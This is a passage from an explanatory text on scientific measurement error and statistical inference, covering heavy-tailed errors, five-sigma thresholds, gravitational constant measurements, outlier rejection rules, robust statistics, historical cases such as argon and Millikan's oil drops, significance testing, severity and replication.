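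The data fit Student's t distribution much better. This is the family of curves that supplied the technician's multiplier of 2.26, and its shape depends on a number $\nu$, called the degrees of freedom. Far from the centre, the chance of exceeding $z$ falls roughly as $1/z^{\nu}$. Bailey's best-fitting values of $\nu$ were 1.6 for the laboratory comparisons, 2.0 for nuclear physics, 2.8 for particle physics and 3.3 for medicine. When $\nu$ is 2, doubling a large $z$ makes that chance about four times smaller. Under the normal curve, doubling $z$ from 5 to 10 makes it nearly 40 quadrillion times smaller. Statisticians say a curve like Bailey's has heavy tails.

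Heavy tails also weaken the case for averaging the results of different laboratories. If $\nu$ is 2 or less, the errors have no finite standard deviation, and the formula for the standard error no longer applies. If $\nu$ is 1, the average of a thousand results is no more reliable than a single result. Bailey therefore recommends medians and other methods that a few extreme values can't dominate. (Rules for throwing suspicious readings away raise problems of their own.)

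Small samples like the technician's can't explain the heavy tails, because most of the published uncertainties rest on far more data. Bailey looks for the cause in how researchers search for mistakes. They repeat a measurement at different times or with different equipment, and investigate if the results disagree. These checks are more likely to reveal a large bias than a small one, but independent checks are hard to make because people, methods and theories carry over from one to the next. With only a few effective checks, some large biases go undetected. Bailey's mathematical model of this process produces nearly the right curve, but only with an extra assumption about how common biases of each size were before any checks. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

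Some of the failures are ordinary blunders. One laboratory reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 ± 0.82 units when the true value was about 31. Other failures would have been hard to foresee. At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), several measured half-lives disagreed with everyone else's because a ring holding the samples in place had slowly slipped over 35 years.

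Great care helps. Six experienced national laboratories reached a $\nu$ of about 10 when they compared physical standards such as mass and length, but only about 2 when they measured things like the mercury in salmon.

Bailey's figures measure disagreement, which isn't quite the same as error. Two clinical trials may disagree because they studied different kinds of patients, and both can be right. The widest disagreement in the medical data concerned fever after two types of whooping-cough vaccine, where the trials differed in their populations and in what they counted as a minor side effect. Such differences make the medical record look worse than it is. But laboratories that share a biased method will agree with one another and all be wrong, and $z$ can't detect that. Bailey also found that physics results published close together in time agree better than those published far apart, which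 suggests that shared methods or expectations make them more alike. For physics at least, the true errors may well have heavier tails than the table shows.

### The five-sigma convention

Particle physicists deal with chance errors by setting a very strict threshold. "Sigma" is their word for a standard deviation. They announce a discovery only if, without any new effect, the chance of a result at least as extreme would be below the chance that a normally distributed quantity lands more than five standard deviations above its mean, about 1 in 3.5 million. (Bailey's 6 in 10 million is twice this because $z$ counts differences in both directions.)

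Suppose physicists expect 10,000 collisions of a certain type from known processes. Chance would make the count vary with a standard deviation of about 100, so they need at least 10,500, or five standard deviations (five sigma) above the expected count, to claim something new. The threshold is so high partly because they look in many places. In a search through 1,000 independent energy ranges, a three-sigma rule would produce at least one false alarm more often than not. With a five-sigma rule, the chance of any false alarm is about 1 in 3,500. Bailey writes that physicists adopted the five-sigma rule after "bitter experience" with results that later disappeared.

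The rule gives no such protection against bias. If the physicists have miscalculated and known processes really produce 10,300 collisions, then a count of 10,500 is only about two sigma above what they should have expected, and an excess that large happens by chance about once in 40 times. More data make the problem worse, because with a hundred times as many collisions, the same 3% mistake creates a false excess of 30 sigma.

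Physicists therefore allow for systematic errors when they calculate sigma. In this example, an allowance of 3% would raise sigma from 100 to about 316, and the excess of 500 would count as only 1.6 sigma. But physicists can allow only for errors they have thought of. Bailey mentions that early six-sigma evidence for faster-than-light neutrinos did not survive to publication.

Bailey nevertheless supports the five-sigma convention, because the actual error rate may be far higher than the nominal 1 in 3.5 million. In the particle physics data, 95% of pairs of measurements differed by less than 3.7 standard uncertainties, and 2.4% differed by more than 5. A physicist who requires five sigma may therefore get something like the 5% error rate that other scientists hope to get from two. This is only a rough guide, because Bailey compared repeated measurements of known quantities, not claims of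 discovery.

### Overconfident error bars

Physicists have measured some constants of nature repeatedly for more than a century, which lets them check earlier error bars against later, better values. In *Systematic errors in physical constants*, the American statistician W. J. Youden wrote that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by a large multiple of the error that either had estimated. He held that the calculated errors had no more to do with the real ones than "the neatness of the laboratory" did.

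Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff systematically studied this record in 1986, in a paper later reprinted in a collection as *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (2012). According to *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, they found that physicists had systematically made their error bars too small for every constant in the study except one. The exception was the ratio between two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance. Everyone knew this ratio ought to be 1, and the results clustered around 1 more tightly than their error bars would predict, with odds of 200 to 1 against such close agreement. The experimenters had probably, without meaning to, kept looking for mistakes until they got the expected answer and then stopped.

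Repeated measurements can agree with one another and still be wrong. Between 1935 and 1941, measurements of the speed of light converged on a value about 17 kilometres per second below the modern one. The American physicist Raymond Birge reviewed them in 1941 and gave an uncertainty of only 4 kilometres per second.

Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, compared old and new values for several hundred properties of particles and atomic nuclei. Depending on the type of quantity, between 15% and 30% of the old values differed from the new ones by more than two of their own standard errors, whereas a normal distribution would give 5%. For example, the electron mass recommended in 1961 was 3.3 standard errors from the 1990 value. These percentages are conservative in one respect, because Shlyakhter left out every case off by more than ten standard errors.

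The old values were still fairly accurate. The 1961 electron mass was wrong by less than 1 part in 20,000. In Shlyakhter's *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (1994), successive measurements of the free neutron's lifetime get closer to the modern figure. But the stated uncertainties shrank just as fast as the errors, so physicists got no better at judging how wrong they might be.

### Newton's constant

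The constant $G$, which sets the strength of gravity, is the worst case among the major constants. Gravity between laboratory-sized objects is extremely weak. Experimenters usually measure it with a torsion balance, in which weights hanging from a thin fibre or strip twist it slightly when other weights pull on them.

CODATA, the committee that recommends values for the fundamental constants, bases its figure for the gravitational constant on 16 measurements. They disagree so much that the committee multiplied all their uncertainties by 3.9 before combining them (*CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants*, 2024). Before this correction, the three worst results were 7.7, 6.8 and 4.8 standard uncertainties from the value that best fitted all 16. The recommended value is now 6.67430 ± 0.00015, in units of $10^{-11}$ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻². An earlier German result was 50 standard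 uncertainties from the accepted value, and Bailey reports that the team needed eight years to trace the error to a plausible but false assumption about one component.

The result at 7.7 came from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) in France. A team at NIST decided to repeat that experiment instead of designing a new one. *Design of electrostatic feedback for an experiment to measure G* (2022) explains that using the same balance with different people in a different laboratory might reveal the source of the disagreement. The team borrowed the French balance, rebuilt the electronics and, as Scientific American's *One scientist's 10-year quest to calculate the strength of gravity* reports, replaced the disk that carries the hanging weights.

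The team's leader, Stephan Schlamminger, worried about steering the result towards the French value, so a colleague altered some of the recorded masses by a secret number and sealed the number in an envelope. Schlamminger nearly opened the envelope in 2022 but noticed an effect of air pressure that he had overlooked. He opened it in July 2024, and in April 2026 NIST announced the result, 6.67387, which is 0.0235% below the French one. (*Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026) gives 6.67366 in its abstract, which makes the gap slightly larger.) Although the two teams used the same balance, their results are more than six standard uncertainties apart, going by the uncertainties they state. Unless gravity differs between France and Maryland, at least one team has a bias much larger than it allowed for.

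The NIST measurements also disagree with one another. The team used copper weights and then sapphire ones, and measured the pull on each in two ways, which gave four values. They either let the balance twist and measured the angle ("free" mode) or applied a voltage that held it still ("servo" mode). Kumar (2026) calculates in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic* that the four values scatter almost three times as widely as their stated uncertainties allow, although NIST described the copper and sapphire results as virtually identical.

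Kumar noticed that free mode gave a higher value of $G$ than servo mode for both materials, by 57 parts per million with copper and 150 with sapphire. Sapphire is less than half as dense as copper, so it produces less than half the gravitational pull. A small constant twist from some other source, the same in every run, would therefore distort the sapphire result about twice as much. A calibration error that scaled with the pull would distort both equally, but that explanation fits the data much worse. Kumar can't say what causes the extra twist or which mode is wrong, but experimenters could test the idea by moving the outer weights further away. If the extra twist is real, the gap in parts per million between the two modes should grow as the pull weakens.

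Changing the conditions has revealed something that no number of repeated runs with copper could have shown, but it hasn't yet produced a better value of $G$. Terry Quinn, who led the French experiment, told Scientific American that for most purposes the recommended value "is as good as we need at the moment".

Kumar also reanalysed the older measurements without the French result and found that the uncertainties of the other 15 still had to be about three times as large. NIST's new value conflicts sharply with the earlier average if its stated uncertainties are correct, but is unremarkable if they are too small by the same factor. Kumar predicts that, if the pattern continues, the next independent laboratory to measure $G$ will typically miss the earlier average by about three times its own stated uncertainty.

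## Outliers

Six readings from one instrument are 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 20. The last is an outlier, an observation much further from the others than one would expect under the assumed error distribution. Someone may have written 20 when the instrument showed 10. The reading may also contain an ordinary random error, though one this large would be very rare. Or a real but unknown effect may have influenced that one measurement.

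Statistics helps mainly with the second explanation. The first five readings average 10.0 with a standard deviation of 0.158, so the sixth lies 63 standard deviations above their mean. Even allowing for the small sample, if errors were normally distributed, one reading would be this isolated in only about three samples in a million. Such readings would be more common if the errors were heavy-tailed, like those behind the extreme disagreements that Bailey counted.

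If the scientist can rule out chance, the cause could still be a slip of the pen or a new phenomenon. The six numbers would be the same in either case, so no calculation from them can distinguish between the two. The scientist needs other evidence, for example from the notebook, the instrument or a new measurement.

### Exceptions to universal and statistical claims

The importance of an odd observation also depends on the claim it bears on. "Every electric charge is a whole multiple of the electron's charge" is a universal claim, so one genuine exception refutes it. It is harder to establish that an exception is genuine, because the fault may lie in an assumption about the instrument (Duhem's problem).

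A merchant who says that each seed has a 95% chance of germinating makes a statistical claim, which allows for exceptions at a stated rate. If a gardener plants 100 seeds, the claim implies that about five will fail. Even 20 failures wouldn't contradict it. But the chance of 20 or more would be about one in ten million, so by Cournot's principle the gardener has good reason to reject the claim, or at least the assumption that the seeds fail independently. (Seeds from a packet that got damp may all fail together.)

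The claim that errors are normally distributed is statistical too. It implies that about one reading in 370 will lie more than three standard deviations from the true mean. One reading that far out would be mildly surprising among ten, but we should expect two or three among a thousand, and a scientist who deletes them all as mistakes is throwing away good data.

### The criteria of Peirce and Chauvenet

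In 1852, the Harvard mathematician Benjamin Peirce, father of Charles Sanders Peirce, published a rule for rejecting suspect readings that takes the number of readings into account. *Peirce's criterion for the elimination of suspect experimental data* (Ross, 2003) quotes its principle. An astronomer should reject the suspect readings if the probability of the full set of errors is smaller than the probability of the remaining errors multiplied by the probability of making exactly that many abnormal observations. Without that last factor, an astronomer could always improve the fit by rejecting more readings.

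Peirce's calculation is laborious, so people use tables. For six readings, one of them suspect, the limit is 1.610 standard deviations from the mean.

William Chauvenet, another American astronomer and mathematician, offered a simpler rule in 1863. The astronomer calculates how many readings at least as far out as the suspect one a normal distribution would produce in a sample of that size, and rejects the suspect if the answer is less than one half. As Weisstein writes it in *Chauvenet's Criterion*, the condition for $N$ readings is

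$$N \, P(|Z| \ge z) < \tfrac12$$

where $z$ is the reading's distance from the mean in standard deviations and $Z$ follows the standard normal distribution. For six readings the limit is about 1.73.

The six readings above, including the outlier, have a mean of 11.67 and a standard deviation of 4.08. The 20 lies 2.04 standard deviations from that mean, so both rules reject it. The other five readings have a mean of 10.0.

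The rules sometimes reject different readings. Ross applies them to ten pressure readings of 89.0, 90.0, 98.1, 99.0, 100.2, 101.2, 101.5, 102.0, 102.0 and 103.0 kilopascals. Chauvenet's rule keeps them all, which gives a mean of 98.6. Peirce's rule rejects 89.0 and then 90.0, which raises the mean to 100.9. The choice of rule changes the mean by more than the standard deviation of the eight remaining readings, which is 1.66.

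Ross prefers Peirce's rule, partly because Chauvenet's "one half" is arbitrary. In large samples of valid, normally distributed readings, Chauvenet's rule also discards half a reading per sample on average, and about 39% of the samples lose at least one. But Peirce's rule assumes normal errors too, so if large errors are naturally common, it will also wrongly treat them as abnormal. *Detection of outliers in measurements* (Bruno and Svoronos, 2012) lists Chauvenet's rule as one of the two methods that chemical analysts use most.

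Harold Jeffreys raised another objection in 1932. Suppose an astronomer rejects every reading beyond four standard deviations, and one reading lies at 4.5. Removing it shifts the mean and shrinks the standard deviation. A second reading that was inside the limit may now be outside it, and removing that one may put a third outside.

### Why a limit of three standard deviations can fail

Many people reject any reading more than three standard deviations from the mean. With six readings, this rule can never reject anything, because an extreme reading also inflates the standard deviation used to judge it.

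Let one reading lie a distance $d$ from the mean. Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the other five must add up to $-d$. Their squares are smallest in total when the five are equal, at $-d/5$ each, and then come to $d^2/5$. The sample variance is the sum of all six squares divided by five, so

$$s^2 \ge \frac{1}{5}\left(d^2 + \frac{d^2}{5}\right) = \frac{6d^2}{25}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \frac{d}{s} \le \frac{5}{\sqrt 6} \approx 2.04$$

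In a sample of $n$ readings, none can lie more than $(n-1)/\sqrt n$ sample standard deviations from the mean. With six readings the limit is 2.04, and the 20 is already close to it. Replacing the 20 with 2,000 would still put that reading only 2.04 standard deviations from the mean. The limit first exceeds three when there are 11 readings.

Limits that depend on the sample size avoid this problem. Grubbs's test, for which NIST gives the formula, has a limit of about 1.89 for six readings at a 5% risk of a false alarm.

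Two outliers can still hide each other, a problem statisticians call masking. Suppose the 10.2 had also come out as 20. The mean is then 13.3 and the standard deviation 5.19, so each 20 lies 1.29 standard deviations from the mean and Chauvenet's rule keeps both. According to MathWorld, Peirce's rule is less vulnerable to masking because it can test several suspect readings together. But its limit for two suspect readings among six is 1.299 standard deviations, so it narrowly keeps both as well.

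Pearson and Chandra Sekar (1936), in *The Efficiency of Statistical Tools and A Criterion for the Rejection of Outlying Observations*, analysed masking in a test that William Thompson had proposed the year before. The test exactly controls the risk of rejecting good readings, but when Pearson and Chandra Sekar constructed five small samples with obvious outliers, it found an outlier in only one. If a user accepts the loss of one good reading in every ten samples, the test can't reject two readings from a sample of fewer than 11, or three from a sample of fewer than 22, however extreme they are.

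A statistician could design a better test for two outliers on the same side of the mean, but it would work badly for two on opposite sides. Pearson and Chandra Sekar compare a statistician who doesn't know which case to expect to a carpenter called to an unknown job with only one tool. An all-purpose tool will probably be worse than the right specialised one, but the wrong specialised tool may be useless.

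### Robust statistics

A statistician can use an estimate that hardly depends on the 20 instead of deciding whether to discard it. The median of the original six readings is 10.05, halfway between the third and fourth. If the last reading were 2,000 instead of 20, the mean would rise to about 342, but the median would still be 10.05.

The Swiss statistician Peter Huber gave this approach a general theory in 1964. In his contamination model, each reading comes from a normal distribution with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and from some other distribution $H$ with probability $\varepsilon$:

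$$F = (1-\varepsilon)\,N(\mu,\sigma^2) + \varepsilon H$$

The statistician doesn't need to know $H$, which could describe copying errors or a faulty sensor. The aim is to estimate $\mu$ reasonably well whatever $H$ is, as long as $\varepsilon$ is small.

Huber's estimate is a compromise between the mean and the median. It treats any reading farther than a chosen distance from the estimate as if it lay exactly at that distance, so nobody has to judge whether the reading is good or bad. With a distance of 0.33, which is 1.5 times a robust measure of the scatter in the six readings, the reading of 20 counts as 10.40 and the estimate is 10.07.

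Statisticians compare estimates of the centre by their breakdown point, the smallest share of the readings that could move the estimate arbitrarily far if replaced with arbitrary values. A single bad reading can ruin a mean, however large the sample, while ruining a median takes half the readings. No reasonable estimate of the centre can do better, because once most of the readings are bad, nobody can tell from the data alone which ones are good.

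The median is less precise than the mean if the data are normally distributed. In large samples its standard error is about 25% larger, so the median of 157 readings is about as precise as the mean of 100 readings. Outliers can remove this advantage. If one reading in ten comes from a normal distribution with the same centre but three times the standard deviation, the mean and median are about equally precise. If the stray readings have ten times the standard deviation, one in a hundred is enough to make the median more precise.

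Robust measures also help find outliers. Iglewicz and Hoaglin, in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, suggest measuring each reading's distance from the median and dividing it by the median of those distances. They multiply the result by 0.6745, which makes it comparable to a number of standard deviations, and label anything above 3.5 an outlier. The reading of 20 has a score of about 45. In the sample with two 20s, where the older rules detected no outliers, each 20 has a score of about 34.

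Robust methods don't remove an error that all the readings share. They also give little weight to extreme values, which are sometimes the ones that matter. If an insurer receives 99 claims for €1,000 and one for €1,000,000, the median claim is €1,000 but the mean is €10,990, so premiums based on the median would be far too low to cover the claims.

### Rayleigh's nitrogen

In 1892 the British physicist Lord Rayleigh got two different weights for nitrogen. When he removed the oxygen from air with red-hot copper, the remaining gas was about one part in a thousand heavier than when he removed it with ammonia. In *Density of Nitrogen*, he asked the readers of the journal *Nature* for suggestions. He had suspected that traces of hydrogen, the lightest gas, caused the difference, so he had added some hydrogen before the purification. The weight didn't change, which showed that his apparatus removed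 it.

In *Argon*, a lecture he gave in 1895, Rayleigh said that people instinctively try to get rid of a discrepancy but ought to magnify it. In the ammonia method, only about a seventh of the nitrogen came from the ammonia and the rest from the air. He therefore replaced the air with pure oxygen, so all the nitrogen came from ammonia. The difference in weight between this nitrogen and nitrogen from air grew about fivefold, to half a per cent. He then made nitrogen from other chemicals. His globe held between 2.2985 and 2.3001 grams of chemical nitrogen in five samples, and between 2.3100 and 2.3103 grams of nitrogen from air in three.

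No single weight stands out. With all eight pooled, the most extreme would lie only 1.2 standard deviations from the mean, and neither Peirce's rule nor Chauvenet's would reject it. The pooled mean of 2.3032 grams would be wrong for both gases. The pattern appears only when the weights are grouped by the source of the nitrogen.

Rayleigh first thought that chemical nitrogen was too light because some of its molecules had split into atoms. He expected split molecules to recombine, but a sample he kept for eight months didn't change in density. The alternative was that nitrogen from air contained something heavier. Henry Cavendish had looked for such an ingredient in the eighteenth century by using electric sparks to combine the nitrogen in air with oxygen. A residue of about 1/120 of the nitrogen remained.

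Rayleigh repeated this with stronger sparks, while the chemist William Ramsay absorbed the nitrogen with red-hot magnesium. Both were left with a new gas, which they named argon. It makes up about 1.2% of what Rayleigh had called atmospheric nitrogen and is about 43% denser than nitrogen, which accounts for the half per cent difference in density.

### Millikan's oil drops

The American physicist Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge by timing charged oil drops as they fell through air and then rose in an electric field. He wanted to show that every drop carried a whole-number multiple of one basic charge. Felix Ehrenhaft in Vienna disagreed and reported charges smaller than that on metal particles.

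Millikan's 1913 paper gives results for 58 drops and describes them as "not a selected group". But the American Physical Society's *August, 1913* points out that his notebooks record many more drops between February and April 1912 than he reported. Some historians say that he discarded measurements to strengthen the case for a basic charge. The American Physical Society reports that David Goodstein of the California Institute of Technology analysed the notebooks and concluded that Millikan left drops out because he hadn't completed the observations.

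Both sides can agree that leaving out an incomplete run is reasonable if Millikan would also have left it out had the charge come close to the value he expected. If he left out drops because their charges looked wrong, the remaining charges were bound to match his expectation. The same danger arises whenever researchers choose their exclusions after seeing the results. The notebooks can't fully settle which he did, because a physicist who gets an unwelcome result may look harder for a fault in the run and find a real one.

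Millikan also selected drops openly. He mostly used those that took between 10 and 40 seconds to fall a set distance, because he couldn't time faster drops accurately, and air currents and random molecular motion disturbed slower ones. *Robert A. Millikan meets the credibility revolution* (Wilcox, 2016) notes that a strict econometrician would object, because Millikan calculated the charge partly from the falling speed, but finds the choice "eminently reasonable". Wilcox regrets only that nobody knows why Millikan chose 10 and 40. With the field off, a drop's speed depends on its size and not its charge, so this rule doesn't directly favour whole multiples of a unit charge.

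The physicist and historian Allan Franklin later recalculated the electron's charge with the omitted drops and found that it hardly changed. This gives more support to Millikan's average than to his claim that every charge is a whole multiple of the electron's, which a single fractional charge would refute. Later experiments have supported that claim. His value was still about 0.6% too low, probably because he used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. That error affected every drop, so selecting different drops would not have removed it.

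### The Antarctic ozone readings

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen sharply each spring. NASA had been measuring ozone from a satellite since 1978. In the popular story, its software had discarded the low readings as errors, and NASA's scientists found the ozone hole in their own data only after Farman's paper appeared.

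The software did flag low readings. The satellite measured ultraviolet light scattered back from the atmosphere, and the software calculated the amount of ozone by comparing this light with 21 standard profiles. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) says these profiles covered totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units. (One unit is a layer of pure ozone a hundredth of a millimetre thick.) The software couldn't reliably process values far outside that range. *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (Gavin, 2017) puts the lower cut-off at 180 units and adds that nobody had observed a value below 200 before 1983.

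Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on the NASA data, say that the team noticed the flags in June 1984, within hours of processing the readings from October 1983. They first suspected the ageing satellite, but its readings elsewhere in the world were normal, which is hard to explain by a general fault. They compared the satellite with a trusted instrument at the South Pole, which had recorded about 300 units, roughly twice the satellite's figure. The South Pole readings were wrong because someone had read the wrong channels on the instrument. In October 1984, new South Pole data agreed with the satellite, and that December the team submitted a summary of the results for a conference in August 1985.

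Farman remembered it differently. In an interview that a reader quotes below Gavin's post, he said that NASA was flagging about 70% of the October data but "no-one was looking at it". He also thought that NASA knew about the low values by about January 1985, before his paper came out. The December summary, which Gavin's post reproduces, is strong evidence against the popular story because the team wrote it five months before Farman's paper. But it doesn't show how quickly anyone noticed the flags, and the main evidence on that is the memory of people with a reputation at stake.

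The software had kept the flagged values, so the team could process them again with profiles extended to lower amounts of ozone. The team might have recognised the hole sooner if it had known about the measurements at Halley Bay. Jonathan Shanklin, one of Farman's co-authors, had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellite data could confirm readings of around 200 units. The letter went to a centre in Virginia that didn't run the satellite instruments. The centre that ran them would not process that month's data for another eight months.

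## Controlled experiments and repeated tests

The NASA team could compare its satellite with other instruments, but nobody could rerun the Antarctic spring of 1983 with one condition changed. Experimenters can do something close to that by choosing which condition to vary, holding others as steady as they can, and assigning treatments to patients or cups at random. Errors still occur, but experimenters can calculate how often chance alone would produce a result like theirs.

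### Eight cups of tea

The British statistician Ronald Fisher explained the reasoning with another tea taster, a woman who says she can tell whether the milk went in first. His method doesn't need a prior probability for her skill. In *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea*, a chapter from his 1935 book *The Design of Experiments*, Fisher (1956) proposed giving her eight cups in random order, four with milk first and four with tea first. She knows this and has to pick out the four with milk first.

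She can pick four cups one after another in 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 ways. Each set of four can be picked in 24 orders, so there are 70 possible sets, and only one is completely right. If she can't taste the difference, she has 1 chance in 70, or about 1.4%, of a perfect score. That is the p-value of a perfect score, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the hypothesis under test and the model's other assumptions are true. Fisher called the hypothesis under test the null hypothesis. In this experiment, it is that her choices have nothing to do with the order of pouring.

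If she gets three of the four right, the chance of doing at least that well by guessing is 17 in 70, or 24%. Sixteen of the 70 sets have exactly three right, and Fisher also counted the perfect set. Better results have to be included because any exact score is improbable in a long test, just as any exact number of white pebbles is improbable in a long series of draws from Bernoulli's urn.

Fisher called it usual and convenient to ignore results with a p-value above 5%. By that standard, a perfect score is significant and three out of four is not. But a non-significant score doesn't prove the null hypothesis, because the woman might be right only slightly more often than a guesser, and no finite experiment can rule out every slight advantage.

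Fisher also did not think that one perfect score would establish her skill. If many guessers took the test, about one in 70 would pass, so "no isolated experiment, however significant in itself" is enough to demonstrate a natural phenomenon. He required a procedure that would rarely fail to give a significant result when repeated. This is more demanding than Cournot's principle, which lets a scientist reject a model after a single improbable event named in advance.

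### Two kinds of error

The woman could complain that one mistake ruins her score, although she only claimed to be right more often than not. Fisher proposed making the experiment more sensitive. With twelve cups, she can mix up one pair and still reach significance, because a guesser does at least that well only 37 times in 924. Alternatively, the experimenter can toss a coin to decide how to prepare each of the eight cups. A guesser then gets at least seven right only 9 times in 256.

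Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed a theory of this kind of sensitivity in 1933. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, they doubted that any test based on probability could by itself provide valuable evidence about whether a particular hypothesis is true. They looked instead for rules of behaviour that would keep people from being wrong too often "in the long run of experience". Someone who follows such a rule can still reject a true hypothesis (a type I error) or accept a false one (a type II error). Power is the probability of avoiding a type II error when there is an effect of a stated size.

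Here is how some possible rules would work in the version with a coin toss for each cup:

| Cups | Correct answers required | A guesser passes | Power if she is right 75% of the time | Power if she is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0.4% | 10% | 43% |
| 8 | 7 | 3.5% | 37% | 81% |
| 8 | 6 | 14% | 68% | 96% |
| 23 | 16 | 4.7% | 80% | over 99% |

With eight cups, any rule that rejects more guessers also rejects more skilled tasters. Using more cups can reduce both errors. Neyman and Pearson compared choosing a rule to deciding how many judges' votes should convict a prisoner, which depends on whether it is worse to punish the innocent or release the guilty. They left that balance to the investigator, much as Jeffrey left the threshold for acceptance to the people who use a result.

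Fisher rejected the idea of a type II error in significance tests, because only the null hypothesis is exact enough to yield probabilities. He was right that "she has some skill" doesn't imply any particular number of correct answers. But an experimenter can still ask what would happen if she were right 75% of the time, and needs some assumption like this to decide how many cups to prepare. The test's power also matters for interpreting the result. If she fails the test that requires seven out of eight, that is weak evidence against a 75% skill, because someone with that skill would fail it 63% of the time.

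### Severe tests

Neyman and Pearson's error rates describe a long series of tests, while a scientist usually wants to know what one result supports. The philosopher Deborah Mayo also uses the error rates to judge single results. *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023) traces to Popper her basic idea that data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had little chance of finding a flaw in the claim. Machete (2026) explains in *Statistical Significance Revisited* that a claim passes a severe test only if the data agree with it and it would very probably not have passed if it were false.

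*First Look at N-P Methods as Severe Tests* (Mayo, 2018) illustrates this with an accident at a water plant. After repairs to the cooling system, engineers need to know whether the water it discharges averages more than 150 degrees Fahrenheit. They take 100 measurements at random times. Single measurements have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, so the standard error of the mean is 1 degree.

Suppose the mean comes out at 152 degrees. If the true average were 150, a mean below 152 would occur 98% of the time, so the claim "hotter than 150" has passed with a severity of about 0.98. If the true average were 151, a mean below 152 would occur 84% of the time, so the severity for "hotter than 151" is 0.84. It is 0.5 for "hotter than 152" and only 0.16 for "hotter than 153". The measurements are therefore good evidence that the true average is above 150, but poor evidence that it is above 153.

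A p-value doesn't make this distinction. With 10,000 measurements, the standard error would be 0.1 degrees, and a mean of 150.2 would be as significant as 152 was before. But the severity of the claim "hotter than 151" would be practically zero. Severity also helps with results that are not significant. If 100 measurements average 151, "no hotter than 150" has a severity of only 0.16, while "no hotter than 153" has a severity of 0.98.

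A severity of 0.98 does not mean there is a 98% probability that the water is too hot. Bayesians object that the engineers need this probability, and that it can be much lower. Suppose an engineer gives a prior probability of one half to an average of exactly 150 and spreads the other half evenly between 150 and 155. After a measured mean of 152, Bayes's theorem gives a 78% probability that the water is hotter than 150. Spreading the second half between 150 and 170 instead gives 48%. Machete discusses a general version of this objection, that a p-value near 0.05 multiplies the odds against the null hypothesis by only about 2.5 to 3.4. If the odds were even, this would raise the probability that the null hypothesis is false from 50% to between 71% and 77%.

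Machete replies that the gap comes from putting so much prior probability on a single value. If the engineer treats all temperatures as equally probable beforehand, the probability that the water is hotter than 150 degrees is 98%, the same as the severity. This is a good reply for the water plant, since nobody has reason to expect an average of exactly 150 degrees. It is much weaker for a claim of telepathy, where an effect of exactly zero is the most credible value, so a severity of 0.98 should not make anyone 98% confident in the claim.

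Christian Robert, a Bayesian statistician, raises a different objection in *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019). He has "no idea whatsoever" how the principle would apply to more complex models. The water example has one unknown average and a known standard deviation, but in a model with hundreds of unknown quantities, there may be no obvious way to rank results by how badly they fit a claim.

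*Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) points out that severity calculations also depend on the model's assumptions. Mayo answers that scientists can test those assumptions in the same way. But if the thermometer always reads 2 degrees too high, the 100 readings won't reveal the error, just as the technician's weighings didn't, and the 0.98 will support a false claim.

### What a second positive result adds

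Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with a power of 80% and a threshold of 5%. They get positive results for 80 of the true hypotheses and, by chance, for 45 of the 900 false ones. So 80 of the 125 positive results, or 64%, are correct. If the scientists then test each of these 125 hypotheses again independently, about 64 of the true ones and 2 of the false ones get a second positive result. A hypothesis with two positive results is therefore about 97% likely to be true.

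Pollanen (2026), in *The Certainty Bound*, puts this in a general form. Let $\pi$ be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and let $\Lambda$ be the power divided by the threshold, here 0.80/0.05 = 16. The probability that a hypothesis with a positive result is true is

$$\frac{\pi\Lambda}{\pi\Lambda + (1-\pi)}$$

Each independent positive result multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by 16, so two multiply them by 256. But if the scientists require two positive results, they miss 36 of the 100 true hypotheses instead of 20.

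The "certainty bound" is a limit on how certain one positive result can be. Even with samples large enough to detect all 100 true effects, the 1,000 tests still produce 45 false positives, so only 100 of the 145 positive results, or 69%, are correct. Pollanen concludes that honest and careful researchers can't exceed 69% by enlarging their samples, and that such a field should use a series of replications as its unit of evidence.

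The arithmetic is right, but the limit applies only if readers know just that the result was "significant at 5%". If researchers collected ten times as many observations, they could require five sigma and still detect almost every true effect of the same size, and chance would account for fewer than one positive result in 10,000. Pollanen accepts that a stricter threshold or a fuller report of the data removes the limit. So the argument counts against a fixed 5% rule but doesn't show that one large experiment must be unreliable.

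Machete's main objection to this kind of calculation is that nobody knows $\pi$. To measure it, scientists would have to know which hypotheses are true, and they find that out by testing. The result depends heavily on the value they guess. With the same power and threshold, one positive result makes a hypothesis 14% likely if 1% of tested hypotheses are true and 94% likely if half are. Machete also objects that the formula uses one figure for power, although power depends on the size of each effect. The 64% is therefore best read as conditional on the assumed values. It is still useful for correcting the common belief that a 5% threshold makes 95% of positive results true.

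Pollanen also argues that negative results can be more informative than positive ones. With a power of 35% and one true hypothesis in ten, a negative result is right 93% of the time and a positive one 44%. But 90% of the hypotheses were false to begin with, so a negative result raises the probability that a hypothesis is false only from 90% to 93%, while a positive result raises the probability that it is true from 10% to 44%. We therefore learn less from a negative result here, even though it is more likely to be right.

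The independence of the tests matters more than their number. Suppose that for one in ten of the 900 false hypotheses, the usual method has a bias that always produces a positive result. A hypothesis with one positive result is then only 38% likely to be true, and a second positive result from the same method raises this to 41%. If the second team instead uses a different method without that bias, a hypothesis with two positive results is 91% likely to be true.

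### Many tests and one report

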